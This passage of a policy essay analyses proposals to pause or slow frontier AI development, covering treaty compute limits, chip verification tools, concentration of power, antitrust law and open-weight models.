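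The upper limit is low enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, would have exceeded it, having taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the limit after about 15 months. They therefore also want to ban research that makes general AI more capable, while allowing work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They dislike restricting research but argue that a limit on computing would otherwise become useless.

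Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are powerful Nvidia AI chips, outside a monitored building. In 2025 that many chips cost about $500,000. If each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the upper limit, but only a week to reach the lower one. The treaty would therefore be much better at preventing large secret training runs than small ones.

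Governments would lift the restrictions when alignment researchers had solved problems successfully for years, experts agreed that their methods worked, and controls on misuse were strong. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because once one existed, inspectors would have to control how people used it as well as what they trained, which would be far more intrusive.

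### What inspectors could check today

Auditors with employee-level access can already compare a company's claims with its computer records. METR has had such access at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project thinks that if penalties were harsh, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to check how companies divide their computing power. It still prefers auditors inside the companies, and expects them to be enough for rules within the United States if the government backs them with enforcement. But thezvi says companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A law would have to specify exactly what evaluators could see.

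To enforce a waiting period, auditors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research. An engineer who uses the model to speed up a program might be improving the company's website or its next training run. The group thinks auditors could learn to tell the difference with practice.

Countries that distrust each other need stronger evidence. Besides monitoring electricity use, governments can trace the specialised chips that frontier training needs, because few companies can make them. Inspectors can also watch a data centre in person. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to ban, so governments could interview many of them.

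The missing tools would let countries check compliance without seeing everything.

| Tool | What it would do | State |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | Let a protected part of a chip sign a record of what it ran | Exists, but hasn't proved itself against a hostile government |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Prove a claim about a computation without revealing the computation | Exists, but too slow for frontier models |
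| Network tap | Record traffic between chips, which is much heavier in training than in answering users | Needs development for this use |
| Chip that can only run models | Prevent the owner from using it for training | Needs development |
| Register of existing chips | Show whether a country is hiding enough for a training run | Needs intelligence work and inspections |

The chip register may be the hardest rule to enforce. China and the United States would each suspect the other of hiding chips, so neither could rely on the other's declaration. A company can also switch off or alter software on a chip that inspectors can't find. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they want the government to develop verification tools now so that it has the choice later.

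### Power in too few hands

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, calls the regulator the weak point in Amodei's plan. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but none about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The complaint is somewhat unfair, because Amodei asks for a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary decisions. But the procedure would still depend on the people who run it, and a president could appoint officials who punish companies he dislikes.

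Officials have little room to favour one company under a rule that every frontier company must give 70 per cent of its computing power to customers. They have a great deal more if the rule depends on assessors' estimates of each company's risk. The AI Futures Project prefers risk estimates in principle because they can match the actual danger more closely, but admits that a hostile government could abuse them more easily.

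Of the proposed rules, the treaty would concentrate power the most, since two governments would lead a council with authority over everyone else's AI. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger is greater without a treaty, because between one and ten people might control the first aligned superintelligence. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, the council would be the more immediate threat to freedom.

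### A pause that never ends

Governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency ends. Amodei's waiting period expires automatically, but he sets no limit on how long an agency could extend it. The treaty has no end date, and the proposal calls for preparing for a delay of decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

Congress could make a pause expire unless it voted for renewal, so people who wanted more time would have to persuade a majority. But companies would know the expiry date and could save up money, data and chips for it.

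A pause in the United States alone seems more likely to end too early than too late. As China caught up, American companies and politicians would press the government to let development resume, even if the safety work was unfinished. A treaty that included China would remove much of that pressure, so it would need to state more clearly when the pause ends.

### Rules written by the companies they bind

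Le Pogam also objects that companies with many lawyers could write the rules and shut out newcomers. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* similarly accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". These objections have some support, since Anthropic has drafted a bill that would regulate Anthropic itself.

But a rule that applies only at the frontier mostly burdens the leaders. If Anthropic has to wait 75 days before using its best model for research, a smaller competitor gains 75 days on it. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to exempt companies and open-source projects below a high capability threshold from licences and audits. With such an exemption, a start-up that made videos would not need a licence or an audit.

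The danger is greater for a company just reaching the frontier. If audits and security cost $100 million a year, a company earning $100 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its income on them, while one earning $1 billion would spend 10 per cent. The government could pay for smaller developers' audits, or charge every developer in proportion to its computing power. When it drafts the law, it should also listen to critics who own no shares in the leading companies.

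### Open models and foreign developers

A waiting period achieves little if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) on the first day, because researchers anywhere could then use the model to improve their own. A law could forbid publication until the wait was over, but it couldn't recall models already online or bind a developer in another country.

For foreign developers, Amodei relies mainly on export controls. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that he supports three bills to strengthen them and wants better security against model theft. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work, so slower American progress would also slow China.

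Some critics think a treaty would fail. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* points out that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the non-proliferation treaty, and argues that American protection did more than the treaty to dissuade others. But nine nuclear powers is far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963, and Scher and colleagues also rely on sanctions and stronger pressure. Their treaty would have to work better than the nuclear one, though, because humanity has survived four countries violating or refusing the nuclear rules, whereas they believe that one superintelligence built in secret could kill everyone.

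### Antitrust law

If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promised one another not to train a model beyond a certain perplexity, they would be competitors agreeing to hold back their products. America's Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and customers who sue and win can recover three times their losses.

Companies that agree to delay AI for safety's sake may still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that cheap engineering would endanger the public. Courts have reason to be suspicious of such arguments, because companies can also agree to delay safety measures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

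Antitrust law is a serious problem for OpenAI's proposal if companies adopt it by private agreement. It hardly affects Amodei's, because each company would be obeying a law, and competitors are allowed to lobby for a law together. Companies can also usually share safety research and agree on common tests. The government could also supervise a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, as it did for medical supplies during the covid pandemic. Nobody knows whether a court would accept the same arrangement for limits on AI, so Congress would do better to write an explicit exemption, restricted to safety and open to outside inspection.

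### When a pause does more harm than none

Fist and colleagues fear that public anger about AI could lead to badly reasoned laws, such as broad bans on new data centres. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its computers for customers and 40 per cent for research. If a ban stopped it from adding computers, it might move a third of the customers' share to research, raising research to 60 per cent. Patients and small businesses would have less access to AI, while research, the most dangerous work, would speed up. The AI Futures Project's minimum share for customers would have the opposite effect.

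A pause could also bind only the companies willing to sign it, which would put the least careful companies in the lead. It could forbid the safety research it was supposed to make time for, or end without any limit on the next training run. Each fault has a fairly obvious remedy, but legislators would have to know about it before they wrote the law. Fist and colleagues suggest that a good rule should, among other things, cover only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage, and be worth having even if AI never automates its own development.

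Preparation matters because American law is slow. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that the Defense Production Act lets the government direct industry in order to increase production, so using it to restrict data centres would invite a legal challenge. An agency often takes 12 to 24 months to write a new rule, and a judge can then suspend it. The AI Futures Project thinks the government could require a slowdown with little preparation. That may be right technically, since a simple pause needs few new tools, but if a judge suspended the order after two months, companies that had spent those months preparing to catch up would be free to do so.
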